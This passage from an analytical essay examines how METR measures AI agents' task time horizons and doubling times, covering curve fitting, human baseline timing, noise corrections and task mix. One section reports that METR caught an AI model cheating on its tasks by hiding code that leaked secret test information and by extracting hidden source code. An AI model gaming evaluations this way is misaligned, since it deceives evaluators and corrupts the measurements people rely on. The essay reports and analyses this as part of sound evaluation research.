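Comparing this figure, about 128 days, with the 204 days in the original paper does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because horizons at every threshold grew faster after 2024. METR's 89 days at the 50% threshold for models since 2024 is a closer comparison, but the two fits start at different dates and include different models, and METR calculated the 89 days before correcting the regularization error. Isolating the effect requires using the same models and the same suite for both fits. AISI did this with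 its own suite of cybersecurity tasks in November 2025 and obtained a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80%.

### Two parameters for the whole curve

Agreement between the 50% and 80% doubling times is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately. It fits one curve with two parameters, *h* and β, to an agent's results on all tasks and calculates both horizons from that curve. METR acknowledges that better performance on tasks near an agent's 20% horizon can therefore lower its 80% horizon. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length, even if the agent's results on short tasks haven't changed.

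Thomas Kwa, who wrote that note, would prefer a more flexible curve that can only go down as tasks get longer. He says METR hasn't used one because the 80% horizon began as a robustness check, the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters, and METR already runs around 300,000 logistic fits to produce its results, mostly for the confidence intervals.

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR tested a change in the opposite direction, giving all agents the same slope. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each kind of curve to the remaining tasks, and checked its predictions for the family left out. The shared slope predicted best on both measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own tests on held-out tasks, and the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Their two new models,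 which keep a shared slope but let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, did better still.

If a model gives every agent's success curve the same slope, each agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the doubling time is the same at every threshold. This result is built into the model, so the model can't be cited as evidence that the threshold doesn't affect the doubling time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this assumption when it projects METR's trend forward with the 50% horizon fixed at five times the 80% horizon.

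The better predictions are still some evidence that agents' slopes don't differ greatly, since separate slopes should predict better if they did. This suggests that part of the flatness of Opus 4.5's curve is noise. But the errors in estimating each slope from about 200 tasks could hide a modest drift.

Even with a shared slope, doubling times are guaranteed to be equal only if difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent's horizon grows quickly through that range at every success threshold. But the 80% horizon reaches that range later than the 50% horizon, so for a while one can be growing quickly when the other isn't.

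### Why a failed one-minute task lengthens the horizon

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. According to METR's note, if it had passed every attempt at every task shorter than 15 minutes, with its other results unchanged, its 50% horizon would fall to 9 hours, even though its record would be strictly better. Its 80% horizon would almost double, to over 2 hours.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter. In the fit, each failure has a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of failure. The penalty is 0.7 for failing a task with a predicted success rate of 50%, and rises to 6.9 when the predicted rate is 99.9%.

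Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks. With a slope of about 0.6, the curve for Opus 4.6 predicts 98% success on a one-minute task, which allows for occasional failures. A steeper curve, with a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, predicts 99.7%. A few failures on very short tasks are enough to make the steeper curve a poor fit, so METR's method produces the flatter one. The flatter curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, with no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it, and it crosses 50% later.

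This is a problem for any use of horizons as a scale, because even an ordinal scale has to preserve order, and here an agent that does at least as well on every task gets a 25% shorter horizon. The problem is confined to the top of the range for now. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 had a large drop in its 50% horizon.

METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One caps predicted success at 99.5%, so the predicted chance of failure is at least 0.5% even on the easiest tasks. Another uses a Weibull curve, which comes from statistical models of survival. Others use curves with fatter tails, fit by squared error instead of log loss, or replace the fixed formula with local averages of the data. The figures below for four of the curves are approximate because they are calculated backward from a table in METR's note.

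| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, one slope for all agents | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

Across all the reasonable methods, the time horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 vary by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The estimates for most other models vary less. The single-slope curve was best at predicting left-out tasks. Most of the logistic fits, the Weibull curve and one of the local-average methods did about as well as one another, so the data give no reason to prefer any one of them over the rest.

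For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. This would slow the apparent growth of the 50% horizon and speed up that of the 80% horizon. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 1 hour to 12 hours in 346 days, a doubling time of 97 days. Cutting only the later figure by 35% would lengthen the doubling time to 117 days.

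The regularization error that METR fixed on 3 March 2026 also affected horizons by changing the slope. The old fit included a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Flattening a curve while keeping its average success rate about the same rotates it around a point near the middle of the suite. The error therefore tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which made the 50% doubling time slightly too short. It generally lowered 80% horizons. METR's current code still contains the penalty, but at a strength too low to have any practical effect.

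### Typical tasks and random tasks

METR's curve depends only on human time, but two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent. Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data in 2026 with an item-response model that includes these differences. In his model, average difficulty rises linearly with log human time, and each task deviates from that average by a random amount. He also assigned the slopes to tasks instead of agents, as is usual in educational testing.

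The random part was large. A task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20.

When tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, an "80% horizon" can mean two things. Moss's **typical** horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. His **marginal** horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

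To see why they differ, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing an average one-hour task, with a slope of 1. Suppose also that, at each length, a third of tasks are average, a third are as hard as average tasks 4.7 times as long, and a third are as easy as average tasks 1/4.7 as long.

- On 15-minute tasks, the agent's success rates are 80% on the average ones, 46% on the hard ones and 95% on the easy ones. The mean is 74%.
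- On one-hour tasks, the rates are 50%, 18% and 82%, and the mean is 50%.

At 15 minutes, hard tasks lower the mean success rate much more than easy tasks raise it, because success can't exceed 100%. At one hour, the two effects cancel. The typical and marginal horizons are therefore the same at 50% success, but the marginal horizon is shorter at 80%.

Moss found that the marginal horizon is roughly an order of magnitude shorter than the typical one, and Zhao also gives this as the study's main result. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the typical 80% horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal one at 0.8 minutes, a factor of about 26. METR's original estimate was about 15 minutes. Moss thought the marginal horizon was the right one for practical purposes, since an employer gives an agent whatever tasks come up, not just average ones.

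Moss first took METR's figure to be a typical horizon. Kwa replied that it was closer to marginal, because METR fits its curve to every run on every task of a given length, whether hard or easy. The variation in difficulty therefore already flattens the curve. Moss accepted that METR doesn't calculate the typical horizon, but doubted that it calculates a true marginal one, because it never explicitly averages over tasks of different difficulty.

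I find no reason in this exchange to treat METR's 80% horizons as tenfold too long.

 

Alex Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, had built a similar Bayesian model, also with marginal horizons. Its 80% horizons for recent frontier models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's estimate of the spread in difficulty was too large because it included errors in the task lengths that METR had estimated without timing anyone. Barry had used only timed tasks when calculating horizons. The absolute length of the 80% horizon is very uncertain, because two careful models of nearly the same data gave different results, Moss's below METR's figure and Barry's above it.

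This dispute matters much less for the doubling time. In Moss's model, going from the typical to the marginal horizon divides every agent's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. To see how the choice affects a forecast, Moss estimated when the 80% horizon would reach 125 years, a milestone for automated coding in one set of forecasts. With equal weight on two accelerating trends, his mean date was about June 2030 for the typical horizon and April 2031 for the marginal one. But the factor is the same for every agent because the model gives slopes to tasks and not to agents. Like METR's single-slope curve, it assumes that the threshold doesn't affect the doubling time.

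The shape of the trend made more difference. Moss fitted four shapes to agents' abilities over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), two curves that accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well, with average squared prediction errors of about 0.067, but their forecasts were far apart. On the curve that levels off, agents almost never reach a horizon of one month.

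Kwa objected that some of these shapes would probably fit badly if Moss included the models from 2019 onward. Moss then added the older data, and the four shapes still predicted about equally well. He also noted that any single smooth curve is hard to fit to the bend in the trend around 2024. A constant doubling time is therefore one of several good descriptions of the data, and the fit alone gives little reason to expect it to continue.

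### What counts as a pass

Every curve so far is fitted to passes and failures, but on tasks with graded scores, whether an agent passes depends on METR's pass mark. For HCAST tasks, METR uses the target score the human baseliners were trying to reach. For RE-Bench tasks, it uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

When Kwa and colleagues kept the graded scores instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to nearly two hours, about double its usual value. They thought this overstated the model's ability, because on most tasks averaging a score of 50% is easier than matching a person half the time. They also expected it to exaggerate the growth rate. Long tasks are more likely to have graded scores, so keeping those scores raises results mostly on long tasks, which shortens the doubling time.

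Some of the short SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model can get right one time in four by guessing. METR counts lucky guesses as passes. According to Kwa and colleagues, this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and makes no meaningful difference to the results.

Counting a task as a success only if the agent completes it several times in a row also gives shorter horizons.

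### Passes obtained by cheating

In June 2026 the scoring rule became the most important part of the measurement. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

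METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. That is about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The gap is wide partly because, as The Decoder reports, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more.

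Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating, and nobody knows whether that is true. Discarding the runs avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the horizon may depend on details unrelated to task length.

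The treatment of cheating can bias the doubling time even when the same rule applies to every model. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, and could have solved some of those tasks honestly, METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure understates the newer models' time horizons more and makes the doubling time too long. Counting cheating as success has the opposite effect, and could make time horizons appear to grow rapidly when models have only become more likely to cheat.

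### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate below 100%, including rates that no task suite can test. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and a slope of 0.585, which gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. With a slope of 0.87 and the same 50% horizon, it would be about 88 seconds. Both figures depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and METR found that the logistic fits badly in this region.

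METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three tasks in each range. The tasks would also have to include the unusual kinds that cause agents to fail in real work.

Measuring a 99% horizon requires that well under 1% of the tasks be broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero. A doubling time for that threshold would then be meaningless, however much the models had improved.

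We also can't assume that the 98% horizon has the same doubling time as the 50% horizon. In the illustrative example, the 50% horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, while the same formula gives a 98% horizon that shrinks slightly, from 41 seconds to 37.

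## Whose working time sets the length of a task

David Rein said in the AXRP interview that a data-processing script of 20 or 30 lines might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one 15 to 30 minutes. The task's length depends on who does it, so METR has to choose whose time to use and how to combine several people's attempts into one number. These choices change the doubling time only if they change the lengths of long and short tasks by different factors.

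### The baseliners

METR calls a timed human attempt a baseline and the person who makes it a baseliner. It looks for baseliners who would be expected to do the task in real life. Rein said that timing random people off the street would be uninformative because they don't do this kind of work. According to Kwa and colleagues, the baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and sound to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

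The people timed on the tasks are probably much better than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times. But they take longer because they lack knowledge that an experienced employee would have and the task description leaves out, such as where bugs in the program usually turn up. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

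The timing rules differ between the three parts of the suite:

- For SWAA, METR's own employees do the tasks in a web app that starts the clock after they have read the general instructions. METR's usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which would swamp a two-second task.
- For HCAST, outside contractors do the tasks, and their times include reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.
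- For RE-Bench, contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR therefore lists every RE-Bench task as eight hours long. The contractors could use AI tools, so the pass mark, which comes from their scores, may be too high.

The time people spend reading instructions in HCAST can change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time on instructions and submission. Suppose this overhead takes up five minutes of every HCAST time. A 10-minute task then contains 5 minutes of work, and an eight-hour task contains 475. The range between them spans 5.6 doublings of recorded time but 6.6 doublings of work, so an agent's doubling time over this range would be 15% shorter if measured in minutes of work. Recorded time has the wrong zero for measuring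 work, because a task with no work in it would still take five minutes.

### Averages and failed attempts

METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts because people's times on a task are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average.

Thomas Kwa's figure of about 25% for switching to the ordinary average can't apply to every task. The two averages are the same when only one person has succeeded at a task, and there are no times to average when METR has estimated the task's length. Most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths, so the switch would lengthen many shorter tasks and leave most of the longest ones unchanged. The trend would then contain fewer doublings, by at most about a third of one, so the doubling time would be slightly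 longer.

METR leaves out failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench in the original paper were successful. Kwa and colleagues defend this by arguing that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI agents. Some lacked the expertise, and others seem to have got bored or been interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

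Rein said failures contain information about difficulty, but that METR would need more attempts to use it. He suggested survival analysis, a method from medical research. If someone gives up after six hours, survival analysis treats this as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. Kwa's METR note on the limits of time horizons says this would increase the measured length of tasks, but doesn't say by how much.

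The effect could be large for long tasks, since most baselines had to end within eight hours. The table shows what would happen if everyone worked until they finished or eight hours had passed, and if people's times varied as much as METR has found on its tasks (a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logs).

| Typical time with no cut-off | Share who finish in 8 hours | Geometric mean of successful times |
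|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99% | 1.0 hour |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

From the top of the table to the bottom, typical times double four times, but recorded times double only 2.4 times. A doubling time calculated from recorded minutes would be two thirds too long over this range. METR's suite is less distorted than the table because METR estimates the lengths of tasks that nobody completes. Kwa and colleagues still expect some distortion in this direction, because fewer than half of baseliners succeed on many of the longer tasks. They think these tasks may be longer than listed and agents may be improving faster than the trend indicates.

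METR also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners themselves. It was about 1.5 hours, well below the eight one might expect given that METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Still, the result means that an "eight-hour task" is one that takes eight hours for the people who succeed, who may be a minority of those who try.

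### Estimated lengths

In the original paper, METR estimated the lengths of 21 of 169 tasks from quality-assurance runs that didn't follow the baselining rules and from times for similar tasks. In TH1.1, about five in six of the tasks of eight hours or more have estimated lengths. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks for that release.

One task whose length Rein thought METR had estimated is to break a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. The agent has to find two inputs that produce the same code. Researchers have published attacks on the original algorithm, so how long a person takes depends heavily on whether they know which attack to adapt.

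*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes METR's estimates of task length. Nobody had completed the contributor's task under baseline conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both were paid more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusted the tester but disliked the incentive. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

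The contributor suspected that the recorded lengths were too short for timed tasks, which tend to be easier, and too long for estimated tasks, which tend to be harder. Together these errors would stretch the scale and make AI progress look too fast. But when the contributor removed all the estimated tasks and recalculated the trend, the result barely changed, and the long-run trend still reached month-long tasks before 2030.

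A possible reason, which the contributor also gives, is that agents at the time failed nearly all of the estimated tasks. If an agent with a one-hour horizon fails a task, the fit hardly changes whether METR lists the task at 10 hours or 18, but the difference matters a great deal if an agent passes. The check was therefore reassuring about the models of early 2025, but it doesn't apply to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon is in the range where most of METR's task lengths are estimates.

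One of the paper's authors replied that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselines. METR would have liked baselines for every task, but the author doubted it would ever get them.

### A model of speed and demand

Exam designers face a similar problem. Computerised exams record how long each candidate spends on each question, but candidates differ in speed and questions differ in how much work they need. van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, models the time with

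ln(time) = task's demand − person's speed + random variation

The random variation is normally distributed, which makes the times lognormal. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

time = e^demand / e^speed × random factor

Someone whose speed is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, therefore takes half as long on every task.

Demand and speed have no natural zero in this model, because adding 1 to every demand and every speed leaves all the predicted times unchanged. Van der Linden fixes the zero by setting the average speed of the test-takers to 0. A question's demand is then the average log time this population needs for it. METR's choice of baseliners similarly sets the scale for time horizons. If METR replaced them with people three times as fast on every task, all task lengths and horizons would be a third as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

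METR's averages don't separate how much time a task demands from how fast the people who completed it work. If the people who complete the longest tasks are unusually fast, those tasks will look shorter than they would if the same people had done the whole suite. Van der Linden's model can put people who took different tests on one scale of speed, and METR could use it for its baseliners if enough of them had attempted the same tasks.

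In the model, a person works at a fixed speed, with no learning or fatigue. This assumption is reasonable for exam questions that take a minute or two, but doubtful for a contractor who spends a day on an unfamiliar program and understands it much better by the afternoon.

A later version of the model allows speed to matter more on some tasks than on others. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* writes it with an extra number φ for each task:

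ln(time) = task's demand − φ × person's speed + random variation

A task with φ = 0, such as waiting for a program to finish, takes fast and slow people equally long, and the advantage of fast people grows with φ. In *On the Speed Sensitivity Parameter in the Lognormal Model for Response Times*, Becker, Debeer and colleagues (2021) compared the lognormal model with and without φ because an exam with a common time limit can be unfair if speed matters more on one form of the exam than on another. The version with φ can fit real exam data better.

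The doubling time depends on whether φ changes with task length. Suppose it rises steadily with demand, so that φ = *a* + *b* × demand. Leaving out the random variation, the formula becomes

ln(time) = (1 − *b* × speed) × demand − *a* × speed

An expert's time is then a constant times an average person's time raised to the power 1 − *b* × speed. A change of this kind alters the doubling time.

For example, an expert might be twice as fast as the baseliners on a 15-minute task and four times as fast on a 16-hour task. Going from the shorter task to the longer one then takes six doublings of the baseliners' time (15 to 960 minutes) but only five of the expert's (7.5 to 240 minutes). If horizons double every 196 days measured in the baseliners' time, they double every 235 days measured in the expert's.

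### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues timed two groups doing the same work. They took five recent issues, which are requests to fix or change a program, from one of METR's code repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, then gave issues to outside contractors. They have times from both groups for four pieces of work.

| Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Maintainers' verdict on the contractor's work |
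|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 81 min | 16 | acceptable as it was |
| 5 min | 69 min | 14 | acceptable as it was (slightly different task) |
| 5 min | 93 min | 19 | acceptable, with small flaws |
| 20 min | 113 min | 6 | needed changes first |

The researchers also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the issues. The agents succeeded about as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, and less often than one would expect from the maintainers' times. One issue asked for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes, while the contractor needed an hour and a half. The agents failed in all of about 30 runs. These results support METR's advice to interpret a horizon as the time a task takes a person with little prior context.

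Contractors' time predicted the agents' results, even though the two groups had trouble for partly different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools that the repository used, while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the larger codebase.

If maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on tasks of every length, and agents' horizons doubled every 196 days, agents would reach a given horizon in maintainers' minutes 15 to 27 months after they reached it in contractors' minutes.

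But in the table, the ratio falls as the work gets longer, perhaps because a contractor has to spend about an hour learning the code before starting on any issue. An hour plus three times the maintainer's time would be 75 minutes for the short issues and 120 minutes for the longer one, close to what the contractors took. If that formula held in general, an agent whose horizon grew from two hours to four in contractors' time would go from 20 minutes to 60 in maintainers' time. That is 1.6 doublings instead of one, so the doubling time would be more than a third shorter in maintainers' time. From four hours to eight, it would be about a fifth shorter, because the hour of learning becomes a smaller part of the total.

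Four pairs of times are far too few to establish this. Three are for issues of the same length, and the contractor on the fourth, longer issue would have needed more time to produce acceptable work, which would raise the ratio. The longest piece of work took a maintainer almost four hours, but no contractor was timed on it. METR also designs the tasks in its suite to need little context, so learning it should take less time there.

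### The SWE-bench Verified check

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of issues from open-source projects such as Django. Human annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and sorted the tasks into four groups: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Kwa and colleagues assigned these groups lengths of 3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes, then calculated horizons in the usual way.

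The horizons still grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models released in 2024 was 143 days. The difference is largest for the weaker models:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 17 min |
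| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

METR's explanation is that the annotators underestimated the time needed for the easy tasks much more than for the hard ones, at least compared with how long contractors take. To test this, it had contractors do six of the tasks. The four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The two estimated at one to four hours took about 132 minutes on average, close to the assumed 120.

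These figures give a rough estimate of how much the annotators' times distort the trend. The annotators' times rise from 3.9 to 120 minutes, which is 4.9 doublings, while the contractors' times rise from 33 to 132 minutes, which is 2. Each doubling in contractors' minutes therefore corresponds to about 2.5 doublings in annotators' minutes, so a doubling time of 70 days in annotators' minutes would become about 170 days in contractors' minutes. This distortion is more than large enough to account for the gap between 70 and 143 days.

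However, it rests on six tasks, and the contractors' times for the four easy ones differ by a factor of ten. Some of the distortion also comes from METR's choice to count "under 15 minutes" as 3.9 minutes. If it had used 8 minutes, the step to 120 minutes would be one doubling smaller. The horizon of Claude 3 Opus is also uncertain because it is well below the length of the shortest tasks.

The annotators had in mind somebody who already knew the code, as METR's maintainers do. Both comparisons therefore suggest that horizons double faster when tasks are measured by the working time of people who know the code than by that of newcomers, at least while tasks are short enough that learning the code takes up much of a newcomer's time. Neither comparison can show what happens on tasks that take a day or more.

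### Noise in the task lengths

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alex Barry estimated how far the listed task lengths could be from the true ones. Barry compared different people's successful times on the same task, using their geometric mean as a stand-in for the true length. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of that mean. Averaging the times from four successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6.

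Barry checked the estimates on tasks whose length METR had first estimated and for which it later obtained successful baselines. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the baseline time. At least one baseliner completed each of these tasks, so the estimates could be worse for tasks that none completed.

Kwa and colleagues found that adding random noise to the human times barely affected the long-run trend. Barry is concerned about the top of the range, where errors don't cancel. A task listed at 20 hours may take only 10. The opposite error, a 40-hour task listed at 20, should be rarer because the suite probably contains few tasks that long. The times listed for the longest tasks are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and an agent that completes some of these tasks gets a horizon that is too long.

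Nobody can remove the noise directly, because the true lengths are unknown. Barry used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more noise and then works backward:

1. Multiply the length of each HCAST and RE-Bench task by a random factor, using more noise for estimated lengths than for timed ones. Do this 200 times for each amount of added noise, and recalculate the horizons each time.
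2. Fit a curve to show how the horizon changes as the amount of added noise increases.
3. Extend the curve backward from no added noise to the point where the original noise would be gone.

The curve in step 2 has the formula

horizon with added noise = measured horizon × e^(bλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, and λ = 1 adds as much as the data already contain. Setting λ to −1 gives the estimate without noise. For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that doubling the noise would lengthen the 50% horizon by 57% on average, and that removing the noise would shorten it by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

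Barry estimates an overall reduction of 25 to 40% in this model's horizon with METR's standard curve. The lower end comes from a version that used only private tasks. The estimate is very uncertain, and Barry couldn't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. In the simulations that doubled the noise, the horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%.

The correction overlaps with the effect of changing the success curve. The single-slope curve gives a time horizon of 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6, and the correction lowers that by only another 6%. After the correction, the standard, capped, Weibull and single-slope curves all give between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. It would therefore be wrong to apply both the 35% reduction for an alternative curve and the 36% reduction for noise.

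Barry also tried a simpler check, counting every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight. This shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and had less effect on older models. Some horizons remained above eight hours, which suggests that they don't depend on a few wildly overestimated tasks. But the cap doesn't change a two-hour task that METR has listed at six hours, so it may correct too little.

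The noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the error is concentrated at the recent end of the trend, where it makes growth look too fast. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the uncorrected doubling time is 97 days. Shortening only the later horizon by 25 to 40% raises the doubling time to 109 to 121 days, and the 60% reduction that Barry couldn't rule out would raise it to 153 days. When the trend is measured from GPT-2, a 40% reduction lengthens the doubling time by only about 5%.

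The 80% horizons probably need a correction in the other direction, because some tasks listed as short are actually long, and an agent's failures on them make it look less reliable than it is. Barry suggests that the 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, again with wide uncertainty.

None of these corrections accounts for failed baselines, which Barry didn't model. Dropping the failures makes long timed tasks look too short, while noise makes the longest listed tasks look too long. Correcting for both could move Opus 4.6's horizon in either direction.

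## The mix of tasks in the suite

Tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty for an agent that the agent's horizon depends on which tasks METR has put in its suite. Kwa and colleagues caution that a horizon is always relative to a domain and a distribution of tasks.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours on tasks where it can run a test to check its work, and 30 minutes on tasks where it can't. The slope is 1 for both (natural logs). On a suite that mixes the two, the length at which the agent's average success is 50% depends on the proportions:

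| Share of checkable tasks at every length | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 25% | 47 minutes |
| 50% | 85 minutes |
| 75% | 152 minutes |

The agent is the same in every row, and so is its doubling time, because when both of its separate horizons quadruple, the combined horizon does too. But the doubling time changes if the mix of tasks varies with task length. Suppose half of the tasks that take around 85 minutes are checkable, but three quarters of those that take around ten hours are. When the agent's separate horizons quadruple, the measured horizon rises from 85 to about 610 minutes. That is 2.8 doublings instead of two, so the measured doubling time is 30% too short.

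The number of tasks at each length matters less, because METR's curve predicts the chance of success at a given length. Kwa and colleagues reweighted the suite to other distributions of task length and, in a separate test, removed RE-Bench. They report that their results were largely robust to such changes.

### How METR chooses tasks

Kwa and colleagues describe METR's suite as a set of tasks designed to capture skills needed for research or software engineering, so it is not a random sample of anyone's work. For practical reasons, a program must be able to score every task, which favours tasks with a definite answer. No task involves another person or agent, and none requires a mouse. Very few tasks penalise a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. The task environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

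For SWAA, the researchers wrote 71 tasks without looking at how AI models did on them, then dropped the five that more than one baseliner failed. The remaining 66 belong to only five families: choosing a file, deciding which team should handle an alert, routing a request, completing a word of code, and simple arithmetic.

If METR had defined a population of tasks, such as every ticket that a software company closed in a year, each new sample from it would estimate the same quantity, with some random error. When METR revised the suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks. It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so had a slightly different underlying trend.

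### From TH1 to TH1.1

The revision works as a natural experiment on the mix of tasks. METR added 73 tasks that had passed its quality checks only after the original paper. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. Of the 53 revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from TH1. HCAST's share of the suite rose from 57% to 69%, and RE-Bench shrank from seven tasks to five.

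Weak models generally lost ground on the new suite, and strong ones gained:

| Model | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
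| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

A trend line gets steeper when its early horizons are lowered and its later ones are raised. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 188 days on TH1 and every 148 days on TH1.1, although the models and their release dates are the same. Between TH1 and TH1.1, METR's fitted doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models released since 2024. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new suite. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year.

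At the same time, METR switched the software that runs the agents from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both platforms. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both platforms, and each model's horizon was nearly the same on both. It tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria, so the 35% fall in that model's horizon can't be due to the software. METR attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

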